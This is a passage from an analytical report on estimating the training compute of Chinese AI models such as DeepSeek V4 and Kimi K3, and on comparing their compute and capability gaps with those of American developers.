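However, the timing makes it unlikely that DeepSeek trained V4 on Huawei chips. The 950DT wasn't due until late 2026, months after V4's release. The older 910C doesn't support the 8-bit format that DeepSeek trains in. DeepSeek's plans also suggest that it had yet to move its main training to Huawei. According to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, Liang told investors to expect the first Huawei training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. *DeepSeek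 V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) describes the next model, V5, as the one that could extend the partnership from running models to full training.

DeepSeek also needed the 16,000 chips to run its models for users, which could have taken up most of their capacity. Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's paying customers need 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. A fleet of that size could realistically process 11 to 17 trillion a day if it mostly served the small V4-Flash, but only 3 to 5 trillion if it served V4-Pro.

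#### The evidence for Blackwell

In February 2026, a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips (TBPN Digest, *Deepseek's next model reportedly trained on banned Nvidia Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). The official published no technical evidence, but Unemployment Labs supplied some in November, based on the models' weights.

A model's parameters start out as random numbers, which the developer's chips generate from a starting value called a seed. The exact numbers also depend on how the chip divides the job among its cores. Training changes the parameters but leaves traces of the original values. Unemployment Labs searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and core layouts for ones that reproduced those traces. V4-Flash matched a Blackwell chip with 148 cores (a B200 or B300), and V4-Pro matched one with 152 (a GB200 or GB300). V3 matched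 the older Hopper generation, which fits DeepSeek's disclosure that it used H800s.

This is much stronger evidence than an anonymous official's word. With so many combinations, chance alone should produce a best match about 8 standard deviations above random variation. For the six models that matched Blackwell, the best matches were 49 to 1,385 standard deviations above it. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and Unemployment Labs reproduced the V4-Flash result on a physical Blackwell chip.

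The method identifies the chip that generated the starting values. DeepSeek could have generated them on a few Blackwells and then trained the model on other chips, but there is no obvious reason to do so, and it would be odd for the two V4 models to come from different types of Blackwell if DeepSeek had only a handful. Most likely, DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Blackwells, perhaps did some post-training on Ascends, and uses Ascends to run the model for many of its users. That would make nearly all of the statements above true, including Reuters's report that DeepSeek did some of the training on Ascends.

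The weights don't show whether DeepSeek used smuggled Blackwells in China or rented ones in another country. V4's training compute would be 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP in either case. Unemployment Labs estimates that V4-Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for two to three months, with a range of 750 to 6,000 chips. A cluster of that size would fit easily into one commercial data centre.

### Do Chinese developers understate their compute?

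The China-focused newsletter ChinaTalk thinks developers probably underreport their GPU-hours. Its *How Much Compute Does China Have?* bases an estimate of the country's demand for chips on V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours, multiplied by 1.5 "for likely underreporting". It gives two motives for underreporting. A low figure supports a developer's reputation for efficiency, and it makes the developer appear to need fewer chips while US officials are looking for breaches of the export controls.

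ChinaTalk's 1.5 adjustment rests on a judgement that DeepSeek's published hours are too low for the run they describe. Both motives for understating the hours are real, but they don't show how large the understatement is, and ChinaTalk offers no measurement to support the 1.5. The adjustment doesn't cover experiments and failed runs, which ChinaTalk adds separately.

The utilisation test can show which kinds of understatement would be hard to hide. Suppose that DeepSeek misreported V3's tokens, its GPU-hours, or both:

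| What really happened | True tokens | True GPU-hours | True compute (FLOP) | Utilisation an outsider would calculate | True utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures are right | 14.8 trillion | 2.8 million | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% | 33% |
| Hours were 1.5 times higher | 14.8 trillion | 4.2 million | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% | 22% |
| Tokens were 1.5 times higher | 22.2 trillion | 2.8 million | 4.9 × 10^24 | 33% | 50% |
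| Both were 1.5 times higher | 22.2 trillion | 4.2 million | 4.9 × 10^24 | 33% | 33% |
| Only tokens were 3 times higher | 44.4 trillion | 2.8 million | 9.9 × 10^24 | 33% | 99% |

An outsider would calculate a utilisation of 33% whether or not DeepSeek's published figures are true, because the calculation uses those figures. But the true utilisation has to be achievable, which limits what DeepSeek could have hidden. If the published hours are accurate, DeepSeek can't have trained on much more than 1.5 times the published number of tokens, because its chips could hardly have worked that fast. If the token count is accurate, the true hours could be 1.5 times the published figure, but that would mean DeepSeek's engineers used the chips less efficiently than it seemed, and the training compute would be the same.

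The fourth row is the weak point because both figures are self-reported. A developer that understates both by the same factor, however large, still passes the test, so passing doesn't show that either figure is correct.

The test can't detect a false chip name either. H800s and H100s have the same arithmetic speed, and Unemployment Labs' method can't be used to distinguish them. If DeepSeek had trained V3 on restricted H100s and called them H800s, every calculation here would come out the same. This matters because a developer worried about export controls has more reason to hide which chips it used than how many operations they performed.

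Comparing DeepSeek with Meituan provides some independent evidence about whether DeepSeek understates its figures. Meituan wanted to show that domestic chips could handle a very large run, so if anything it had a reason to exaggerate, while DeepSeek had a reason to look frugal. Yet for models with almost the same number of active parameters, Meituan reports 35 trillion training tokens and DeepSeek 33 trillion for V4-Pro. If DeepSeek routinely divided its true figures by 1.5, V4-Pro would have been trained on about 50 trillion tokens, well above Meituan's total. That is possible, but no other evidence suggests it.

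A 1.5-fold increase therefore works better as a high case than as a routine correction. For V3, the central estimate is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and the high case is 4.9 × 10^24.

Developers seem to leave out awkward facts. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's platform in May 2026. Zhipu was the only notable developer it found whose training documents mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek was widely reported to have trained on Ascend chips, but its model cards and technical reports didn't confirm this.

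## Models that publish little, and the compute outside the final run

ByteDance and Alibaba let customers use their best models over the internet but don't release the weights, so outsiders can't count the parameters. When ByteDance released Doubao-Seed-2.0 Pro in February 2026, it compared the model's benchmark results with those of GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro and advertised prices about a tenth of its competitors' (TechNode, 2026). Outsiders can't calculate the model's training compute from those benchmark results or prices.

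Sometimes a closed model has an open relative or a partly disclosed size, and those are the best place to start. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, is an example. Epoch AI lists it as a model of about a trillion total parameters and puts its training compute at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, with a "Speculative" label. The active parameters and the training tokens are the missing inputs, and Alibaba's open models help with both:

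- Qwen3-235B, an open model from the same family, has 22 billion active parameters. Epoch AI's estimate for it, 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, implies about 36 trillion training tokens. Alibaba probably used much the same text for Qwen3-Max.
- Qwen3-235B uses about 9% of its parameters for each token. At that share Qwen3-Max would have 94 billion active parameters, and the rule gives 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP. At the 3% of Moonshot's Kimi K2, it would have 32 billion and the result would be 6.9 × 10^24.

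Epoch AI's figure lies between the two. Entrepreneur's *From TikTok to Frontier AI* reports that ByteDance was still training a model with 10 trillion total parameters in August 2026. By the same reasoning, that model would take roughly 0.6 to 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP if 3 to 9% of its parameters are active and it trains on 35 trillion tokens. Epoch AI lists a benchmark score for Alibaba's newer Qwen3.7-Max but no compute estimate.

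### Estimating compute from benchmark scores

If a developer discloses nothing about size, data or hardware, analysts can try to work backwards from how well the model performs. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes the procedure, which it calls imputation:

1. Collect benchmark scores for many models, including some whose training compute is known.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve of score against training compute, using the models with known compute.
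3. Find the point on each curve that matches the undisclosed model's score, and read off the compute.
4. Take the median across the benchmarks, then adjust for anything known about the developer's chips.

To test the method, Epoch AI removed models with known compute one at a time and estimated each one's compute from the rest. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The published examples include three Chinese models, and the method overestimated all three, by a factor of 1.1 for Qwen-2, 1.9 for Qwen-2.5 72B and 4.6 for DeepSeek-V2. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and the method also overestimated one of Meta's Llama models by a factor of three. But we should expect overestimates for efficient developers, because the curve shows how much compute a typical developer would have needed to reach the same score.

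Epoch AI's more recent figures show how much efficiency varies. The scores here are on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale:

| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | 4.4 × 10^24 | 143.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 9.7 × 10^24 | 149.7 |
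| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.1 |

Kimi K2.5 scores slightly higher than Grok 4 with about an eightieth of the compute. The comparison is imperfect because K2.5 came out six months later, the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, and each score is uncertain by several points. Even so, inferring K2.5's compute from Grok 4's because their scores are similar would give a large overestimate.

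The method also goes out of date. Epoch AI found that the best index score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024, around when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI chose not to impute compute for reasoning models because their scores may relate to training compute differently, and this now excludes most of the models people want estimates for. Estimates can be wrong even when they compare models from one company. Moonshot's scaling efficiency improved 2.5-fold between Kimi K2 and K3, so a curve fitted to K2's generation would put K3 at about 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 2.2 × 10^25.

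Training on another model's outputs biases the result in the same direction, because it raises scores while using little compute. Denain found in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, rise about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. If a developer gained six points by training on a competitor's answers, imputation would give an estimate about three times the compute it used. The method stops working near the top of the scale, where scores are close together. K3 and the five models Moonshot compared it with in its launch post, *Kimi K3*, all scored between 91 and 94% on GPQA Diamond.

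Estimates based on benchmark scores are too low when a developer uses compute inefficiently. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI guesses that ByteDance's Doubao Pro performs worse than its training compute would suggest. Epoch AI could make that guess only because it could estimate the compute for an earlier Doubao-pro directly, at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, from the model's parameter count and the size of its training data. Benchmark scores alone would probably have given a lower figure.

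### What two stock-market listings revealed

All of these methods estimate the final training run, but developers also spend compute on experiments, failed runs, data generation and models they never release. Companies rarely say how much. In January 2026 two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to disclose what they spent on computing for research and development. Most of their models are public, so Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, could estimate what the final runs cost and compare the two. They set the results beside Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI:

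| Company | Period of spending | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Developers pay to train a model months before releasing it, so Denain and Wu matched each spending period with the models released one quarter later. For MiniMax, that meant models released during 2025. A final run here includes post-training, and a base model counts once even if the company also released a fine-tuned version.

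Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each run by dividing its FLOP by the FLOP an H800 performs in an hour at realistic utilisation, which gives GPU-hours, and multiplying by a rental price. They assumed $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour and 15 to 35% utilisation for pre-training, then repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values from those ranges. It is less clear what they assumed for reinforcement learning, because the main text gives 5 to 20% utilisation and the appendix gives 1 to 10%. The lower range would make the final runs more expensive and raise their share.

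Denain and Wu consider whether MiniMax's share is higher because a company behind the frontier can copy what works and do fewer experiments, but they note that Z.ai doesn't fit that explanation. The difference also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost they could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, the same as Z.ai's, though this is a lower bound because the total still includes research on Hailuo. Z.ai's share is probably somewhat too high because its disclosed spending covers rented computing but not the servers it owns.

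The finding common to these companies is more certain than their ranking. For every dollar they spent on final runs, they spent about $4 to $10 on research compute in total. So even if a Chinese developer did a final run in Malaysia, most of its research computing may have happened elsewhere.

### Converting dollars into FLOP

The same formula works in reverse for a company that discloses spending but not compute:

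FLOP ≈ dollars ÷ price per GPU-hour × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

With an H800's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, Denain and Wu's assumptions give these results:

| Price and utilisation | FLOP per dollar | MiniMax, $141 million | Z.ai, $216 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00, 15% | 1.8 × 10^17 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| $2.00, 25% | 4.5 × 10^17 | 6.3 × 10^25 | 9.6 × 10^25 |
| $1.50, 35% | 8.3 × 10^17 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^26 |

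The figures are probably too high, because they apply the utilisation of a training run to all the compute. Denain and Wu point out that chips sit idle more often during research, while engineers fix bugs or restart failed jobs. If MiniMax's final runs reached 25% utilisation and the rest of its work only 10%, the total at $2 an hour would be 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 6.3 × 10^25. The final runs would account for 42% of the operations but only 23% of the spending, so their share of spending would be a poor estimate of their share of FLOP.

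### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

The six-operation rule applies to training on text that already exists. In reinforcement learning, the model must first generate the text it trains on. It attempts a problem, software scores the attempt, and training makes the successful choices more likely. Generating each token takes two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes six more, for a total of eight.

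Moonshot's K3 shows how large this stage has become. The abstract of its technical report, *Kimi K3*, describes reinforcement learning on general, coding and "agentic" tasks, in which the model uses software tools over many steps. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, Moonshot created 51,219,741 sandboxes, or isolated virtual computers, for training and evaluation, and each agentic attempt ran in one. Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train nine specialised versions of K3, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort. It then trained the final model on that model's own attempts, which the nine versions graded.

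The number of sandboxes gives a rough estimate of the compute used for reinforcement learning. At eight operations per active parameter, each token K3 generates and learns from takes about 8.3 × 10^11 FLOP. If the model wrote an average of 10,000 tokens per sandbox, the total would be 4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2% of K3's pre-training. At 50,000 tokens it would be 2.1 × 10^24, or 10%, and at 200,000 it would be 8.5 × 10^24, or nearly 40%. The true figure could be lower because some sandboxes were used only for evaluation or were copies Moonshot made to score a finished attempt, or higher because the estimate leaves out the nine graders and any reinforcement learning that needed no sandbox. A reasonable guess is that reinforcement learning added about 10% to pre-training compute. Epoch AI puts Kimi K2 Thinking, the reasoning version of K2, at 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 40% more than K2's pre-training,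 presumably to allow for later stages.

Reinforcement learning takes a larger share of chip time than of operations, because chips spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory while a model generates text. If K3's reinforcement learning ran at 5% utilisation and its pre-training at 25%, reinforcement learning with 10% as many operations as pre-training would need about half as much chip time. This work is easier to spread over several sites than pre-training, because it doesn't all need one huge cluster. Moonshot ran an experiment with million-token attempts on only a few hundred GPUs.

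The rule also leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training text written by a model. *Kimi K2* mentions a large-scale pipeline for producing examples of tool use. Generating a token takes a third as many operations as training on it, if the two models are the same size. A model of K2's size would use 6.4 × 10^22 FLOP to generate a trillion tokens, about 2% of K2's pre-training compute. The amount becomes significant when a developer discards most of the output. If Moonshot kept one draft in ten, producing a trillion tokens of kept text would take 21% of K2's pre-training compute.

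### Compute that someone else spent

Distillation, as the term is now commonly and loosely used, means training a model on another model's outputs. If the other model belongs to a competitor, the developer benefits from a training run it didn't pay for.

Distillation takes little data. *Keeping up with the GPTs* calculates that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models. Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, has accused MiniMax of distilling Claude on a large scale, and the paper estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens from the model. Training a model of K3's size on that many tokens would take 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.3% of K3's pre-training compute.

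Distillation's effect on capability is much larger but harder to measure. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute a developer needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size with one-sixth as many training tokens. Its developers also used other techniques, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold reduction. Small distilled models tend to contain less factual knowledge, and a developer that wants a strong reasoning model still has to do its own reinforcement learning.

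When a developer distils a competitor's model, an estimate of the developer's training compute should exclude the compute the competitor used. Suppose a Chinese developer uses 1 × 10^25 FLOP and distillation lets it match a model that would normally take 3 × 10^25. An analyst who inferred the larger number from benchmarks, and then found that the developer's known chips could supply only a third of it, might wrongly conclude that the developer had a hidden cluster abroad, when the competitor had already done the missing computation in its own data centre.

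#### The allegation against Moonshot

In July 2026, about a week after K3's launch, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot in a post of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3. The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* reports that Kratsios described a "sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models, which switched between ways of accessing them to avoid detection. In the same post, he alleged that Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. Kratsios published no evidence, and Moonshot didn't respond to a request for comment. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, replied that distillation contributed to K3's success but wasn't the main reason for it.

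Ball's view fits the timing better than a claim that K3 owes its abilities to Fable. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot had at most 37 days to use the public version. That is too late to have shaped much of K3's pre-training, though Moonshot could have used Fable's outputs near the end of post-training. Kratsios's broader charge about American models is easier to believe, since The Next Web notes that Anthropic had accused Moonshot of distilling earlier Claude models. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* says that Moonshot built all nine of K3's grader models itself, but this doesn't rule out distillation, because Moonshot could have trained the graders on Claude's outputs too.

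None of this changes the estimate of K3's training compute, but it does affect how impressive the number is.

### How wide a range to state

A range should reflect the worst input, and independent errors partly cancel out. If the active parameters and the tokens could each be wrong by a factor of 2, the estimate is uncertain by a factor of about 2.7, not 4, because the two are unlikely to be at the same extreme together. (To combine factors, take their logarithms, add the squares and take the square root.) That suggests the following rule:

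| State a factor of | When these facts are available | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Active parameters are known, and tokens are either published or can be bracketed from similar models | Kimi K3 |
| 3 | Total size is known but active parameters and tokens come from related models, or the developer disclosed its spending but not its compute | Qwen3-Max |
| 10 | Only benchmark scores, prices or unconfirmed reports are available | Doubao-Seed-2.0 Pro |

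Adding 10% for reinforcement learning gives a central estimate of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP for K3's whole final run. The low estimate is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the highest figures for both pre-training and reinforcement learning give 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so both ends of the range are within a factor of 2 of the central estimate. The factor of 10 comes from combining a fivefold error in imputation with a threefold difference in efficiency or distillation, which gives about 7, and rounding up because the curves are old.

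Epoch AI's own confidence labels imply wider ranges. Its 90% interval extends a factor of three either way for "Confident", ten for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". These ranges suit a database of thousands of models but can be too wide for a single model. Epoch AI labels its estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro only "Likely", although DeepSeek published both inputs to the calculation. For Qwen3-Max, the "Speculative" range covers 5 × 10^23 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but the comparison with Alibaba's open models rules out most of it.

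The training compute of Doubao-Seed-2.0 Pro has to be estimated from the earlier Doubao-pro and the largest open Chinese models of 2026. A sensible central guess is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range of 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^26. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would need about five weeks to reach the low end and about ten years to reach the high end. This range is too wide to show whether ByteDance needed chips abroad.

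## Comparing Chinese and American training runs

Dividing one compute estimate by another combines the errors of both. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 1.5 × 10^25, a ratio of 4.4, but labels both figures "Speculative". Taken literally, those labels would allow the ratio to be wrong by a factor of more than 100. Some of the error in such comparisons is unavoidable, but much of it comes from comparing unlike things:

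- Estimates calculated from size and data should be kept apart from estimates imputed from benchmark scores. Epoch AI calculated 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP for ByteDance's Doubao-pro and imputed 3.6 × 10^25 for Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus. Imputation is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so these figures don't show which run was larger.
- Both estimates should cover the same part of training. OpenAI spent about a tenth of its 2024 research compute on final runs, so comparing a DeepSeek final run with OpenAI's whole research budget would exaggerate the gap about tenfold.
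- The models should have come out at about the same time. With frontier training compute growing fivefold a year, a model released six months later than another would have 2.2 times the compute.

The growth rate also converts a ratio into a lag:

lag in years = log(compute ratio) ÷ log(annual growth)

At fivefold growth, a fivefold gap is a lag of one year and a twentyfold gap is a lag of 22 months.

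### The two-year lag of early 2025

The best-known measurement of the gap comes from an Epoch AI study of models released up to 7 January 2025. It tracked the ten largest models at any given time from developers in China and the ten largest from everywhere else, then kept only the language models, which left 49 Chinese models and 60 others. Since late 2021, training compute had grown 2.9 times a year in China and 4.8 times a year elsewhere. At 2.9 times a year, Chinese developers would need about two years to reach the training compute already used elsewhere.

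Another fit, which explained the data about equally well, gave Chinese growth of 3.5 times a year and a lag of 1.5 years. Using only the largest model at each date gave growth of 3.1 times a year for China and 4.2 times elsewhere. The study also imputed the compute of 11 important models, including GPT-4o, but Epoch AI found that this did not noticeably change the result.

The two years are the time China's training runs would take to reach the size that other countries' runs had already reached. Growth of 2.9 times a year for two years implies that the other countries' runs were about 8 times larger. Because those runs were growing faster than China's, they had passed China's level only about 16 months earlier. The 16-month lag is the one that should be compared with the capability gap, because analysts usually measure that gap from when American models first reached the score that Chinese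 models have now.

### Where the largest runs stand now

The table lists the largest runs with published or calculable estimates. The K3 figure includes reinforcement learning.

| Model | Country | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | US | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative |
| Grok 3 | US | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | Training time and hardware |
| Claude Opus 4 | US | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Guess from related models |
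| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative |
| GLM-4-Plus | China | 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | Imputed from benchmarks |
| Doubao-pro | China | 2024 | 2.5 × 10^25 | Size and data |
| Kimi K3 | China | July 2026 | 2.4 × 10^25 | Known size, assumed data |
| Qwen3-Max | China | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | Speculative |

If both trends had continued, the gap would have grown from about 8 times in January 2025 to about 18 times in July 2026. Grok 4's compute is about 21 times K3's, which is close to the forecast partly by luck. Grok 4 was already a year old when K3 came out, and American developers have probably trained larger models since. They don't publish the facts needed for an estimate, and Epoch AI has no compute figure for Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.1.

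Growth in Chinese training compute is also hard to check. The largest calculated estimate for a Chinese run has not risen since 2024. If the training compute of Doubao-pro's successors had grown 2.9 times a year, it would have passed 10^26 FLOP by the spring of 2026. One of them may have reached that level, but ByteDance discloses too little to tell. Growth rates also vary between developers. The training compute of DeepSeek's largest model grew about 2.2 times a year between V3 and V4-Pro, while Moonshot's grew about sevenfold in the year between K2 and K3. In April 2026, Epoch AI concluded that the gap in training compute had grown, "though not dramatically so", and the data doesn't support a much stronger conclusion.

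#### The 10^25 and 10^26 marks

The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute to identify models that may pose "systemic risks". In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models above that threshold, four of them Chinese: GLM-4-Plus, Doubao-pro, Zhipu's earlier GLM-4 (1.2 × 10^25) and Huawei's Pangu Ultra (1.1 × 10^25). Qwen3-Max is probably above it too, and K3 almost certainly is, because even its low estimate is 1.2 × 10^25. The estimates for LongCat 2.0 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are too close to the threshold to tell whether the models exceed it.

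Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds* (2025). The report projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one.

No Chinese model is credibly estimated above 10^26 FLOP. K3 would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach that level, more than four times what any Chinese developer in the earlier estimates has reported. The range for Doubao-Seed-2.0 Pro extends to 2 × 10^26, but only because outsiders know almost nothing about it. ByteDance's unfinished 10-trillion-parameter model is more likely to have passed 10^26, which falls within its estimated range. If it has, it did so at least 18 months after Grok-3.

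### The capability gap

Chinese models look much closer to American ones in capability than in training compute. Every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

K3's launch led some observers to declare the gap closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited K3's first place in front-end coding (the visible part of websites), and Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, ranked it third on its overall index. The analyst scaling01 disagreed in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier* (2026), calculating a preliminary ECI of 155.5 for K3 (90% interval 153.9 to 158.2) from the first available results. American models had reached that level 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier, or 6.1 months earlier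 based on fitted trend lines. The commentator thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, also put the lag at four months or more, with a best guess of six.

Estimates of how far a model trails the frontier can differ by months depending on the benchmarks used. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, evaluated DeepSeek-V4-Pro on benchmarks it had chosen in advance, some of them unpublished. CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the frontier, while the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report implied a gap of about two months.

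| Yardstick | Chinese model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, average since 2023 | Best at each date | 7 |
| ECI, preliminary score | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Artificial Analysis index, as calculated by scaling01 | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| CAISI's benchmarks | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8 |
| DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2 |

A lag in months can also shrink when the gap in scores doesn't. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best models with open weights, many of them Chinese, trailed closed ones by an average of 8 ECI points, or four months. At the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would be a lag of seven months. The lag seems to have been shorter because the frontier was advancing unusually fast.

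### Why capability lags less than compute

Ordinary progress in methods explains part of the difference, because a developer that uses the same compute later gets a better model. K3 took about as much compute as GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, by Epoch AI's estimate), but it came out 40 months later and scores about 30 ECI points higher.

Moonshot reports in *Kimi K3* that better methods made training 2.5 times as efficient as for K2. Suppose efficiency improves by that factor every year in both countries. With compute growing fivefold a year, American developers' effective compute would then grow by a factor of 12.5 a year. A twentyfold compute gap would put Chinese models 14 months behind in capability, compared with 22 months in compute. A seven-month capability lag would correspond to a compute gap of only 4.4 times. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a related theoretical argument that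 the capability gap can shrink even as spending diverges, because models trained on a constant budget also benefit from better hardware and methods.

The largest American and Chinese training runs with direct estimates in mid-2025 were Grok 4 and Doubao-pro, and Grok 4 used twenty times as much compute. But Grok 4 is a poor basis for comparison, because GPT-5 outperformed it a month later with perhaps an eighth of the compute. GPT-5 used an estimated 4.4 times as much compute as Qwen3-Max, exactly the gap that a seven-month lag implies. Both compute estimates are so speculative that the exact match is a coincidence, but the comparison shows that much of the puzzle comes from using xAI's unusually large runs to represent American developers.

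DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched GPT-5's ECI score eight months later with about a seventh of the training compute. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 2.5 each year, they would account for a factor of 1.8 over those eight months, leaving a factor of nearly four unexplained.

#### Understated compute

Hidden compute is unlikely to explain that factor, because DeepSeek would have to have trained V4-Pro on about 120 trillion tokens instead of the 33 trillion it reported. An undisclosed cluster in Malaysia wouldn't change the estimate. The error could more easily be in the estimate for GPT-5. If GPT-5 took 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is well within the range for a "Speculative" estimate, there would be nothing left to explain.

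#### Selective benchmarks

Developers choose which results to publish, and they can train for well-known tests. CAISI's results show how much this can matter. V4-Pro scored 90% on GPQA Diamond, a public test, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, an unpublished test of translating software between programming languages, V4-Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

Selective benchmarks are a better explanation for the headlines about China catching up than for the ECI gap. V4-Pro's ECI score is level with that of GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier, and CAISI reached the same result using some unpublished tests. If selective benchmarks had greatly inflated V4-Pro's ECI score, the two results should have differed.

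#### More efficient training

The cleanest test of efficiency compares models of similar size and date whose developers published enough to calculate compute. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which took 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and scored about 140 on the ECI. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking took 4.8 × 10^24 and scored 145, while DeepSeek-V3.1 took 3.6 × 10^24 and scored 139, according to Epoch AI. The Chinese developers therefore used compute at least about as efficiently as OpenAI, and Alibaba may have used it more efficiently, although the margins of error overlap. But gpt-oss-120b wasn't OpenAI's best model, so this comparison is weak evidence about the company's most advanced methods.

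There is also little reason to expect a lasting Chinese advantage. Scarce compute encourages developers to try risky ways of saving it, and DeepSeek has invented several. But Epoch AI points out that developers with more compute can run more experiments, and that American companies can copy the methods Chinese developers publish. It also notes that Google and OpenAI developed many of the most important innovations, including reasoning models.

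#### Learning from the leaders

A developer that follows others knows which ideas worked and can skip many that didn't. Several developers produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, and Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth of o1's compute, though the figure for o1 is a guess. Copying still takes time, because a new training run may last three months. Distillation could reduce compute severalfold more, which is about the size of the gap that remains unexplained for V4-Pro.

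K3's uneven results fit this explanation. The Decoder reports that K3 beat every other tested model at front-end coding but solved only about 39% of the hardest problems on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, where some American models approach 90%. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could turn 41 software flaws into attacks that take full control of a program. K3 never succeeded, while the best American models succeeded 20 times on average. The Decoder sees this pattern as support for the distillation allegations, but the support is weak because Moonshot could have produced the same pattern by concentrating its own reinforcement learning on coding, or by having too little compute for the hardest tasks.

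Learning from the leaders, including some distillation, still seems the most likely explanation for most of what remains. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts don't consider that the only explanation for their progress. Seeing what happens when Chinese developers lose access to American models would be a better test. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate China's homegrown capabilities from those derived from the US, and ask how large the gap would be if American developers slowed down.

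Some evidence may come soon. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the Chinese lag could grow to up to nine months amid export controls and a crackdown on distillation. But Nvidia stopped shipping chips to China and Washington restricted remote access, both in November 2026, so a longer lag could reflect the loss of compute as much as the loss of American models to learn from.

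## Judging reports of clusters outside China

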